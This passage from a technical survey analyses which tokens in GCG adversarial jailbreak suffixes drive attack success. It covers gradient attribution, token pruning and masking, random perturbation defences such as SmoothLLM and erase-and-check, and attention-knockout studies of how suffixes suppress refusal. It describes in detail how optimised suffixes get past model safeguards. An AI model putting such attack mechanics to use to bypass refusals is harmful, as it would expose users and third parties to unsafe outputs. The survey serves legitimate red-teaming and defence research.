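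Within the top 1,024 tokens, the helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the gradient ranks, so a token's rank hardly predicted whether swapping it in would help. But the best ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, so the ranking was somewhat better at finding the few swaps that helped a lot.

The gradient can still help separate good candidates from bad ones overall, even if it fails to sort the best. The test covered only the top 0.4% of the gradient ranking, since Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues drew swaps at random from the whole vocabulary, the helpful ones tended to have better gradient ranks.

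Cardoso and colleagues also conclude that the gradient estimate favours certain common tokens and systematically undervalues others. Among the helpful swaps that came from the model's own predictions, many had very good gradient ranks, but a second group, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, ranked at the very bottom. Part of that second group may reflect how often the model predicts punctuation. If the bias is real, it matters for adversarial suffixes because they are full of punctuation and fragments of code.

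The exact pattern may not carry over to jailbreaking, which is a different task. Some features respond to a single word and almost nothing else, so their activation is probably harder to predict from a gradient than the probability of "Sure, here is". The method does carry over, since in both settings GCG uses the one-hot gradient and jumps from one embedding to another.

There is one comparable measurement on jailbreak suffixes, in *Faster-GCG* (2024), which compared the predicted and measured order of loss changes among the tokens that GCG shortlists. The concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none, was 0.044 over 640 samples. This test also covered only the top of the ranking. Gradients may be more informative about which position to change than about which token to put there. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking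 on Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the most successful swaps in a GCG run usually replaced tokens whose own gradient values were positive, meaning that the linear estimate already indicated that those tokens raised the attack's loss.

GCG can tolerate a noisy gradient estimate because it measures the actual loss of every swap it samples before keeping one. A researcher who colours a suffix's tokens by their gradients alone omits this check.

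### Shrinking the tokens with the largest gradients

A different kind of test edits the tokens with the highest gradient scores and observes whether the attack still works. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Token Highlighter*, built a defence on this idea. They take a fixed affirmative sentence $y$, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this.", and score every token in the user's message by the gradient norm of its log-probability:

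$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \rVert_2,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. The defence then multiplies the embeddings of the top-scoring quarter of the tokens by a factor $\beta$ below 1 and lets the model answer the altered message. Setting $\beta$ to 0 would replace those embeddings with zeros. Hu and colleagues used 0.3 for Vicuna-7B and 0.5 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, because stronger edits damage the answers to ordinary questions.

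They tested the defence on 100 harmful requests with six attacks, and counted an attack as successful if the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled the reply unsafe. As a control, they also shrank randomly chosen tokens instead of the top-scoring ones. Without this control, a fall in attack success would show that the edit disrupts attacks, but not that the gradient had found the right tokens.

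The table lists the attack success rates. AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP automatically rewrite the request in readable language. AIM wraps the request in a handwritten role-play, and the many-shot attack puts 32 invented dialogues in front of it.

| Attack and model | No defence | Top-scoring tokens shrunk | Random tokens shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna | 87% | 14% | 49% |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna | 89% | 1% | 72% |
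| AIM, Vicuna | 85% | 5% | 75% |
| Many-shot, Vicuna | 66% | 0% | 29% |
| TAP, Vicuna | 63% | 38% | 55% |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 48% | 27% | 50% |
| GCG, Llama-2 | 50% | 1% | 3% |

On Vicuna, the defence lowers GCG's attack success by 73 percentage points. Shrinking random tokens produces 38 of those points, and choosing tokens by gradient ranking adds the other 35, a difference too large to be chance with 100 requests. On Llama-2, shrinking random tokens produces nearly all of the reduction, and the remaining difference is two requests out of 100. The readable attacks AutoDAN and AIM mostly survive random edits on Vicuna, so the ranking clearly matters there. GCG suffixes break much more easily, so a successful edit to one is weaker evidence that the edit hit the important tokens.

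Even the 35 points on Vicuna may be weak evidence that gradient scores distinguish one suffix token from another. The scores cover the whole message, and in the three GCG examples that Hu and colleagues show, every highlighted token lies in the suffix. If a message has a 12-token request and a 20-token suffix, a defence that shrinks a quarter of the message shrinks eight tokens. If the gradient selects all eight from the suffix, the defence shrinks 40% of the suffix tokens, while a random choice would shrink five of them on average, or 25%. Gradient selection could therefore beat the random control just by favouring suffix tokens over request tokens, even if its ranking within the suffix were arbitrary. A control that drew its random tokens only from the suffix would settle whether that ranking matters.

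The result also depends heavily on how far the embeddings shrink. With the same quarter of tokens on Vicuna, GCG succeeds 14% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.3, 46% when it is 0.4 and 66% when it is 0.5, a pattern that saturation would produce. An experimenter who tried only the mildest edit, $\beta = 0.5$, could conclude that the top-scoring tokens hardly matter.

Another difficulty is that the score is computed for a sentence the attack was not built to produce. A GCG suffix usually makes the model likely to continue "Sure," with "here is", so "I'd" is probably an unlikely next word. Unlikely target words dominate the gradient, so the score may largely measure which tokens affect the probability of "I'd". However, an unlikely target word also keeps the gradient from vanishing when the attack is nearly certain to succeed.

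Results on harmless prompts suggest that the gradient norm is high for tokens that the reply depends on in general, which include the tokens of a jailbreak when there is one. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to 805 ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Vicuna won 77.2% of the comparisons without the defence, 69.8% with it, and 74.3% with random tokens shrunk. For Llama-2 the figures were 76.3%, 74.7% and 77.5%. The method always marks a quarter of the message, whether or not it contains an attack, and in harmless questions the marked tokens were mostly punctuation or words such as "How" and "Please". On Vicuna at least, shrinking them did more damage than shrinking random ones. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) classes the same score as a measure of sensitivity, a more modest description than the original paper's "jailbreak-critical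 tokens".

### When gradient estimates fail inside the network

Neither kind of test shows where the errors come from. The best evidence about their source comes from work on internal components of a model. Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Each component needs its own run, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. The estimate for each component is $\nabla_a M \cdot \delta$, where $a$ is the activation, $\delta$ is the change the patch makes to it, and $M$ is the output of interest.

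This has the same form as the estimate for a token swap, in which $a$ is the token's embedding and $\delta$ is the difference between two embeddings. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split its error into two parts,

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. They then measured where the curvature in $H$ comes from. It would be natural to suspect the patched component itself, since a neuron has its own nonlinear response. But the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). A correction based on the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The main source of error was how the rest of the network responded to the patch.

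This suggests that token gradients may predict poorly, because a token's embedding enters at the bottom of the network and every layer lies between it and the output. However, Zhang and Wang did not test input embeddings, and none of their tasks involved refusals or jailbreaks.

Adding the quadratic term corrects the estimate. This requires only the product of $H$ and $\delta$, not the whole matrix $H$, and takes one additional backward pass through the model. When the patch is so large that a single correction overshoots, dividing it into $K$ smaller steps and correcting each one reduces the bound on the remaining error in proportion to $1/K^2$.

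The table shows some of their results for three tasks: working out which of two people a sentence refers to, recalling a fact, and completing a year with a larger number. The error is the average over the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, larger number | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
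| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The accuracy of the plain estimate varies widely between tasks, even within one model, so gradients that worked in one setting may not work for jailbreaks. The correction does not reliably improve the bad cases. It barely helps with recalling facts, and on Pythia-410M a single step more than doubles the error.

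Gradient scores predict the ranking of effects better than their sizes. Zhang and Wang compared the gradient's ranking of components with the measured ranking using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so if there are no ties, the gradient ordered about 68% to 86% of pairs correctly. Individual components could still be ranked far from their measured position. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest measured effect, but the gradient ranked it 27th and underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

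They also propose a warning sign, the size of the quadratic term relative to the gradient estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla_a M \cdot \delta|}.$$

On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

In the saturated two-token attack from the previous section, each token's warning score is about 3, ten times the threshold. A single correction barely improves the gradient's prediction, but five steps give a drop of 0.488, close to the real 0.498. So the second derivative at the finished suffix can show that the gradient is unreliable even where it cannot correct the estimate.

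For a real suffix, though, this repair would take more computation than calculating exact leave-one-out scores. By Zhang and Wang's count, five steps take ten backward passes per component, which comes to 200 for a 20-token suffix. Exact leave-one-out scores take 21 forward runs. Gradients save a lot of computation over tens of thousands of neurons but very little over 20 tokens.

Gradient scores could still be useful for long prompts, where combining them with exact measurements may work best. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) measured some model components exactly and used the errors to adjust the estimates for the rest. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates. The estimates also tended to be too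 high or too low for the same components across prompts. If token gradients behave the same way, averaging them over many harmful requests would not remove the error.

### Checks for a gradient attribution

The most direct check is to score the tokens of a suffix by gradient, delete them one at a time, and compare the ranking by gradient with the ranking by deletion effect. Both rankings should use the log-probability of the same target opening, so that any disagreement comes from the gradient and not from a change of outcome. The check needs more than one suffix, because with 20 tokens, Kendall's $\tau$ between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a value of 0.3 could easily be luck. It also needs more than one way of removing a token. The nearest result for jailbreaks is the 0.044 in *Faster-GCG*, which concerns swaps and does not directly measure the effect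 of deletions.

Testing single deletions would miss tokens that can substitute for each other, even if the gradient scores agreed with the results. This is one reason to add a random-token control, which removes, for example, the five highest-scoring tokens together and compares the result with removing many random sets of five from the same suffix. Removing the five lowest-scoring tokens is also useful, because the ranking is uninformative if that stops the attack just as often. Hu and colleagues come closest to this check, but they draw their random tokens from the whole message, not just the suffix.

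A gradient attribution should also be stable across target sentences. If the ranking of suffix tokens changes when "Sure, here is" becomes "Certainly, here is", the ranking reflects the wording of the target more than the attack. Hu and colleagues tried three affirmative sentences on Vicuna, and average attack success under their defence was 14.2%, 14.3% and 14.5%. This suggests that the defence works about equally well with each sentence, but they did not compare the token rankings, and quite different sets of tokens could produce the same success rate when the attack is fragile.

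Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Localize and Neutralize* that the choice of target can matter a great deal for attacks hidden in images. They scored the image tokens by the gradient of the first target word's probability and masked the top 5%. After masking, 0.9% of attacks still worked when the model would have begun its reply to the clean image with a different word, compared with 30.9% when it would have begun with the same word. In the latter case, the gradient mostly reflected what makes the model say that ordinary word. Using a score based on the model's last hidden layer lowered that rate only to 24.6%. The same problem could arise in text attacks when the target begins with "I", since both "I can help" and "I can't help" start that way.

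## What happens when suffix tokens are deleted, masked or replaced

Deleting a token and rerunning the model measures the token's effect directly, rather than estimating it from gradients. The most detailed experiments of this kind use machine-generated prompts that look like adversarial suffixes but produce harmless text. There is less evidence on jailbreak suffixes themselves, and it is less direct.

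### Ten-token prompts with harmless continuations

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) gave Wikipedia passages to Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained only to continue text, and recorded its continuations, such as "attack the body's own tissues." For each one, they used a variant of GCG to search for a ten-token prompt that produced exactly the same continuation. They discarded searches that did not succeed within 50 steps, which left 208 prompts whose continuations averaged 8.4 tokens.

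The pruning procedure deleted each token in turn and checked whether the continuation stayed the same. If several deletions preserved the continuation, it picked one at random, then repeated the process on the shortened prompt until no more tokens could be removed. Pruning shortened 73.2% of the 208 prompts, removing an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens. The average across all 208 prompts was about 1.9 tokens, or 19%.

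Greedy pruning handles interchangeable tokens better than a single round of deletions does. In the earlier example, where an attack needs token C and either A or B, greedy pruning would delete A or B and then stop, correctly leaving two tokens. But which of the two it deletes is a matter of chance, so a token's removal doesn't prove that the token had no effect. Greedy pruning also misses tokens that can only be removed together, because it never deletes two at once. The 19% is therefore a lower limit on how much of these prompts is unnecessary.

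Rakotonirina and colleagues attribute the removable tokens to the fixed length of the prompt. Prompts longer than ten tokens only contained more useless tokens, while shorter ones usually failed to reproduce the continuation. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-linguistic tokens made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of the survivors. Pruning therefore removed about 31% of the non-linguistic tokens and about 14% of the word-like ones, so most of the punctuation and code in these prompts affected the continuation.

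### Fillers, key tokens and word order

The next experiment replaced tokens in the pruned prompts one at a time with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in Pythia's training text. About three quarters of the prompt tokens (76.4%) had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average was 303 such substitutes, but the median was 15, so a minority of tokens accounted for most of them.

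Rakotonirina and colleagues call tokens with many substitutes fillers and tokens with few substitutes key tokens. The substitutes for a key token tend to be related to it in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". The substitutes for a filler are mostly unrelated word fragments, digits and parts of names. With a cut-off of 50 substitutes, which the paper uses in its examples, about 39% of the surviving tokens are fillers. An average ten-token prompt then contains roughly two removable tokens, three fillers and five key tokens.

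Deleting a filler token changes the continuation, even though dozens or hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace it without doing so. The filler may only separate its neighbours or keep the other tokens at the right distance from the end. The experiment did not test these explanations, but it shows why a deletion score and a replacement score for the same token can differ.

Even for fillers, most replacements change the continuation. On average, only 303 of 10,000 substitutes preserve it, or about 3%. An experimenter who tried a single substitute, such as a full stop, would probably conclude that nearly every token was essential.

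Some replacements changed the continuation to match the new token. In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" turned "the largest city in Arizona" into "the largest city in Canada". Only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In 59% of these cases, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one, compared with 48% for the original token. This modest difference suggests that individual tokens keep some of their ordinary meaning inside an unreadable prompt.

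People can partly tell which tokens matter once they know the outcome. The four researchers labelled each token as important or unimportant after reading the prompt and its continuation. The tokens they labelled important had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others.

The order of the tokens also matters. The researchers shuffled the pruned prompts and compared the new continuations with the originals using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for overlapping word sequences. The average was 0.03 when they shuffled every token and 0.06 when they left the last token in place. That difference is statistically significant but tiny, since an unchanged continuation scores 1. The same tokens in another order almost never work, so a list of important tokens doesn't fully explain such a prompt.

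In the other two experiments, pruning almost never removed the last token, and nearly every replacement for it ruined the continuation. The last token usually forms a natural pair with the first word of the continuation. Pairs across this boundary were about as common in Pythia's training text as neighbouring words in ordinary prose, but most neighbouring pairs inside the prompts never occurred there.

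The same pruning procedure removed 61% of the tokens from the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the hardest to remove. Ordinary text therefore contains removable tokens too. The unreadable machine-generated prompts contain fewer of them, but those prompts are also only a quarter as long.

Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated the pruning on five other models. The last column of the table gives averages over all prompts, including those that pruning could not shorten.

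| Model | Prompts | Prompts that pruning shortened | Tokens removed, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 73% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-12B | 129 | 86% | 2.9 |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 60% | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 115 | 60% | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 27% | 0.4 |

The last row matters most for jailbreaks. OLMo-7B-Instruct is OLMo-7B trained to follow instructions, and its prompts contained about a third as many removable tokens as the base model's. With samples of about 100 prompts, chance can't explain the gap between 60% and 27%.

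### A learned mask on jailbreak suffixes

Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, looked for redundant tokens in real jailbreak suffixes. Their method gives each suffix token a weight $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the token's embedding by it. The search then minimises

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i,$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is GCG's usual loss for the target opening, $n$ is the length of the suffix and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight stays high only if lowering it would raise the attack loss by more than it reduces the penalty. When a weight falls below a threshold, the method deletes the token. If that raises the loss, the method puts the token back.

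Mu and colleagues tested masking on 50 harmful requests and three chat models. The table shows how much masking shortened GCG suffixes, and the attack success rate with and without it.

| Model | Suffix length | Tokens removed | Success, plain GCG | Success with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20 | 1.2 (5.8%) | 58% | 68% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30 | 3.0 (9.9%) | 64% | 62% |
| Vicuna-7B | 20 | 0.3 (1.4%) | 98% | 96% |
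| Vicuna-7B | 30 | 0.6 (2.1%) | 100% | 96% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20 | 1.0 (5.2%) | 74% | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30 | 3.2 (10.5%) | 80% | 76% |
| Average | 20 | 0.8 (4.1%) | 77% | 77% |
| Average | 30 | 2.3 (7.5%) | 81% | 78% |

In the best case, a 30-token suffix shrank by 40%, to 18 tokens, but a 20-token suffix typically lost less than one token. Average reductions were similarly small for two other attacks. I-GCG, a faster variant of GCG, averaged 1.5% at 20 tokens and 2.4% at 30. AmpleGCG, which trains a model to write suffixes, averaged 4.5% at 20 tokens and 3.5% at 30.

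Taken at face value, the results suggest that most tokens in a GCG suffix matter and a few don't. But the finding that most tokens matter depends on how the method chooses which ones to delete, and the finding that a few don't matter depends on the text they are deleted from.

The rule that restores a deleted token when the loss rises largely explains why the attack kept succeeding. It would protect the attack even if the learned weights were meaningless, because it reverses harmful deletions. A control could test the weights by choosing tokens to delete at random under the same rule. If it removed as many tokens with as little damage, the weights would have added nothing. The paper reports no such control, so its results are better evidence that removable tokens exist than that the weights identify them.

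GCG also keeps swapping tokens while the weights change, so a position's weight partly reflects earlier tokens and is not a score for the token in the finished suffix. After a deletion, the search can also adjust the remaining tokens to compensate. The 18-token result therefore shows that 18 tokens were enough for that attack, but not that a finished 30-token suffix would work as well with 12 of its tokens deleted.

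The amount of pruning also depends on how long the search lasts. Plain GCG took about 74 seconds per 20-token attack on Vicuna and about 1,100 on Llama-2-7B, so a mask had far less time to settle on Vicuna. Mu and colleagues attribute I-GCG's low pruning figures on the smaller models to its fast convergence, which leaves few opportunities to prune. The 1.4% for Vicuna may have the same cause, and if so, it is weak evidence of how many of Vicuna's suffix tokens are redundant.

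Mu and colleagues padded the 30-token suffixes with exclamation marks, which complicates the comparison between the two lengths. If the method deletes an exclamation mark before GCG has replaced it with anything useful, it counts padding as a redundant token. The ten extra positions in the GCG suffixes led to only about 1.4 extra deletions on average, so a few leftover exclamation marks could explain the whole increase. Padding does not always have this effect, since AmpleGCG suffixes lost about one token at either length.

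The claim that pruning leaves attack success unchanged is also less precise than it sounds. With 50 requests, the drop from 74% to 66% on Llama-2-13B could easily be chance, but the true drop could also be much larger. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the change that runs from a 26-point fall to a 10-point rise. Mu and colleagues also scored success by checking replies for refusal keywords, so pruning might have made the replies less useful without lowering the reported rate.

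Punctuation and function words received lower weights than content words, which agrees with the pruning results on Pythia. But the method sets its starting weights from the model's attention to each token, so some of this pattern may have been present before any learning took place.

### Why the two studies find different amounts of redundancy

Rakotonirina and colleagues removed 19% of the tokens from their prompts on Pythia-6.9B, whereas Mask-GCG removed about 4% from a suffix twice as long. Yet it seems that jailbreak suffixes should have more tokens to spare, because thousands of different replies would avoid a refusal, which makes that outcome much easier to preserve than an exact continuation.

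However, Mu and colleagues used refusal keywords only to score the finished attack. They used the loss to decide whether a token could be removed, which is a stricter test than requiring an exact continuation. Deleting a token can make the target opening slightly less probable even though it remains by far the most probable reply. Rakotonirina and colleagues would have removed such a token, whereas Mu and colleagues would have restored it. Mask-GCG therefore probably kept some tokens that didn't affect the model's reply.

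The type of model probably matters too. Pythia continues whatever text it receives, so a prompt only has to make the target words a likely continuation. A chat model has also learned to refuse a strange message or ask what it means, and a suffix has to prevent those responses as well. The drop from 1.2 removable tokens on OLMo-7B to 0.4 on OLMo-7B-Instruct fits this explanation. The two tests differ too much to draw any conclusion from the match between the instruct model's 4% and Mask-GCG's average for 20-token suffixes.

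Greedy pruning of finished jailbreak suffixes would help separate these explanations, especially if researchers ran it once with the loss as the outcome and once with a judge's verdict on the reply. If they could delete many more tokens under the verdict than under the loss, Mask-GCG's low figure would mostly reflect its strict rule.

### The last token when a chat template follows

The last token was decisive in the Pythia experiments because a language model predicts each new word from its internal state at the final position of the input. In those experiments, the last token of the prompt held that position, directly before the continuation. The OLMo-7B-Instruct experiment followed the same procedure, so it does not show what happens when other tokens separate that token from the continuation.

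In a jailbreak, the chat-template tokens come between the suffix and the reply. The final position always holds the same formatting token, so the last suffix token no longer has to form a natural pair with "Sure". Like every other suffix token, it can influence the reply only through attention from later positions. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that blocking the template tokens' attention to the suffix consistently restores refusal. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model's middle layers, tokens after the instruction influence refusal more than the instruction itself does.

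The last suffix token may still have a special role, because it is the closest to the template and the only suffix token that can attend to all the others. But the Pythia result gives no reason to expect it to dominate. Deleting each position in turn across many jailbreak suffixes would show whether it does, provided the experimenters also checked whether moving the template closer to the request had an effect of its own.

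### How few changes break a suffix

Other experiments damage prompts at random and record how many still work. They measure fragility without showing which tokens are responsible.

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used GCG to build 20-token gibberish prompts that made LLaMA-2-Chat and Vicuna produce a chosen sentence. The 800 target sentences came from Wikipedia, news headlines, business emails and toxic statements. No harmful request preceded the gibberish, and a prompt counted as successful only if the reply contained the exact target. Removing or replacing one random token made more than 70% of the successful prompts fail, and changing two or more made over 90% fail.

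These figures amount to an average leave-one-out score of more than 0.7 per token. With 20 tokens, the scores would add up to more than 14, although the whole prompt can raise the success rate by at most 1. Leave-one-out scores overcount in this way when many tokens are jointly necessary. The scores also imply that, on average, fewer than six of the 20 tokens could be removed individually without changing the result.

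Cherepanova and Zou also removed all the punctuation from their prompts, which broke 97% of them. Most of the LLaMA-2 prompts contained punctuation, often several marks, and removing any two tokens already broke over 90% of prompts, so the extra damage is too small to show that punctuation is especially important. The result can still be consistent with the finding that punctuation is easier to prune.

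*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that jailbreak suffixes are fragile. Its tests changed random characters in GCG suffixes for Vicuna and Llama-2 by inserting new characters, swapping scattered characters for others, or overwriting one continuous patch. Changing as few as 5% of the characters at least halved attack success in nearly every case. At 10%, success fell below 1% for some methods, but the paper is inconsistent about which ones. Its text names insertions and patches, while its chart caption names swaps.

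SmoothLLM uses this fragility as a defence. It makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each, and returns one of the replies that agrees with the majority on whether the jailbreak worked. To calculate how often the defence would succeed, Robey and colleagues assumed that an attack always fails if at least $k$ characters of its suffix are changed.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that assumption and found that success declines gradually and does not reach zero. For scattered swaps in GCG suffixes on Llama-2, they fitted the curve

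$$\text{success}(k) \approx 0.292\, e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

where $k$ is the number of changed characters. For one continuous patch, the curve was $0.165\, e^{-0.112k} + 0.043$. Ten scattered changes therefore leave a success rate of about 2%, while a patch of ten leaves nearly 10%.

The gap between the curves may exist because models process tokens rather than characters. In a 100-character suffix made of 20 five-character tokens, changing ten scattered characters damages about eight tokens on average, while changing a patch of ten consecutive characters damages only two or three. The table compares the two kinds of change by the approximate number of tokens they damage.

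| Change | Tokens damaged | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 scattered characters | 2 | 15% |
| Patch of 5 characters | 2 | 14% |
| 3 scattered characters | 3 | 11% |
| Patch of 10 characters | 3 | 10% |

On this rough calculation, attack success depends on how many tokens a change damages and hardly at all on whether those tokens are adjacent. The agreement is weak evidence, because real tokens vary in length and changing one character can split a token into several. The fits are also imprecise, since with no changes the two curves give success rates of 31% and 21% for what should be the same attacks.

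The shape of the curve cannot establish that a suffix relies on a small subset of critical characters, though Kumarappan and Mehrotra take it as a sign of this. A decay rate of 0.376 means that each scattered change stops about 31% of the attacks that are still working, excluding the small share that survives any number of changes. This would happen if 31% of the characters were essential and the rest irrelevant, but also if every character were equally important and changing any one of them had a 31% chance of stopping the attack. Distinguishing these cases requires recording which characters changed in each trial. Even in the first case, 31 essential characters out of 100 would hardly be a small subset, and they could be spread across almost every token.

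*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a defence that deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time and passes each shortened version to a safety filter. If the filter flags any version, the defence treats the whole prompt as harmful. For suffixes up to a chosen length, the defence is guaranteed to catch any harmful request that the filter recognises without the suffix, because one of the shortened versions is always the original request. The guarantee does not assume that suffixes are fragile, so it holds even if the filter recognises the request only after every suffix token is deleted.

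A version of the defence that needs less computation does provide evidence that the suffixes are fragile. It checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, or six out of 20 for a 20-token suffix. If the filter flagged the request only when the whole suffix was removed, this would catch about 30% of attacks. It caught more than 90%, so the filter must have flagged, on average, at least five or six of the 20 shortened prompts. Kumar and colleagues built these suffixes to make a small text classifier, DistilBERT, label harmful prompts as safe, and they used the same classifier as the filter. The result therefore applies to the classifier, and a chat model might start refusing again after fewer or more deletions.

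### Leave-one-out and Shapley scores for suffix tokens

No study found so far reports leave-one-out or Shapley scores for the individual tokens of a GCG jailbreak suffix, using the chat model's reply as the outcome. Several studies come close. For example, *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) applies Shapley values to jailbreaks, but apparently to divide credit among whole attacks.

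Another variant of erase-and-check computes scores much like leave-one-out scores. It tries deleting each token of the prompt in turn, keeps the deletion that produces the highest harmfulness score from the classifier, and repeats the process on the remaining tokens. Without any deletions, 12 adversarial tokens were enough to reduce the classifier's detection rate to zero. After nine rounds, the method detected over 94% of attacks with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, while wrongly flagging fewer than 4% of safe prompts. It was therefore usually enough to delete fewer than half as many tokens as the suffix contained, provided they were well chosen. But Kumar and colleagues used the scores only to detect attacks and did not analyse which tokens the method deleted. Some may have come from the request, since the method searches the whole prompt without locating the suffix.

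*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) added a suffix to a harmful request one token at a time and measured how far each token suppressed a set of internal features that drive refusal. The complete suffixes lowered these features by 72% on Gemma-2-2B and 35% on Llama-3.1-8B. In one example on Gemma, most of the drop came when a single word that framed the request as fiction was added. These suffixes were readable phrases, because GCG had failed on both models. One word in a readable phrase can supply an obvious excuse, so an unreadable suffix may not concentrate its effect in the same way.

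Adding tokens from left to right also tests only one of the many orders that a Shapley value averages over. A sudden jump at one word may therefore depend partly on the words before it, and a later word with the same effect would get no credit.

Filling this gap would require a manageable amount of compute. Leave-one-out scores for 50 suffixes of 20 tokens take 1,050 replies, each judged once. Shapley estimates from 200 random orders per suffix would take about 200,000. For comparison, Rakotonirina and colleagues' replacement experiment on Pythia-6.9B involved roughly 17 million substitutions.

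## How the suffix as a whole reaches the model's answer

Deleting tokens shows that most of an unreadable suffix matters, but not what the suffix does inside the model. Researchers can study this by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the model's internal calculations. In a study published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, Ben-Tov and colleagues used this method to trace how the suffix, treated as one block, changes the reply. Their results show where in the model to look for a token's contribution, but they don't rank the tokens within a suffix.

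### Suffixes that work on many requests

Some GCG suffixes work only on the request they were built for, while others also work on hundreds of requests that the search never used. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this property universality and measure it as the share of a large set of harmful requests that a suffix works on. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that GCG can find widely effective suffixes even when it optimises against a single model and a single request. The best of 50 suffixes built on Llama-2 worked on 92% of the harmful requests.

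The researchers collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B and paired each one with each of 741 harmful requests, producing 889,200 prompts. A judge model graded the replies, and the researchers checked their findings on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models.

The 1,200 suffixes came from only 300 GCG runs, because the sample includes suffixes from intermediate steps of the search as well as finished ones. This gives a useful range from weak to strong attacks. But suffixes from the same run are likely to share many tokens, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 1,200 suffixes from separate runs would.

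### The routes from suffix to reply

Only the attention layers of a language model move information from one token's position to another's. For each position, an attention layer computes weights for that position and every earlier one, which add up to 1. The layer then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of vectors from those positions. The MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers, process each position separately.

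A suffix can therefore influence the reply by two routes. The chat-template tokens can attend to the suffix and pass information from it to the reply, or the reply tokens can attend to the suffix directly. The request tokens can't pass on this information because they come before the suffix and can't attend to it.

The suffix can affect the first word of the reply only through the template, because the model predicts that word at the last template token. It can affect later words by both routes.

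### Blocking the route through the template

Attention knockout tests whether a route matters by closing it. The model first computes a raw score $s_{ij}$ for how strongly position $i$ should attend to position $j$, then converts the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

To block the route from the suffix to the template, the experimenter sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity whenever $i$ is a template token and $j$ is a suffix token. This makes the corresponding attention weights zero, and the model otherwise generates a reply as usual. Because the suffix stays in the prompt, knockout avoids the shift in token positions that complicates deletion.

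When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked this route in successful attacks, nearly all of the attacks failed. However, the model's architecture guarantees part of this result. If the block covers every layer, the first word of the reply cannot depend on which tokens the suffix contains. The model is then likely to begin as it would without a suffix, usually with a refusal, and a reply that begins with a refusal tends to continue as one.

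A variant of the experiment avoids this problem. The researchers again blocked the route from suffix to template, but this time they supplied an affirmative opening for the reply and let the model continue from there. Most attacks still failed, even though the model no longer had to choose the opening and the words of the reply could still attend directly to the suffix.

Supplying the target opening by hand did not make most of the blocked attacks succeed. The suffix's effect on the template tokens must therefore do more than produce the first few words, even though GCG optimises only that opening. An attribution based on the opening alone could miss tokens that matter to the rest of the reply.

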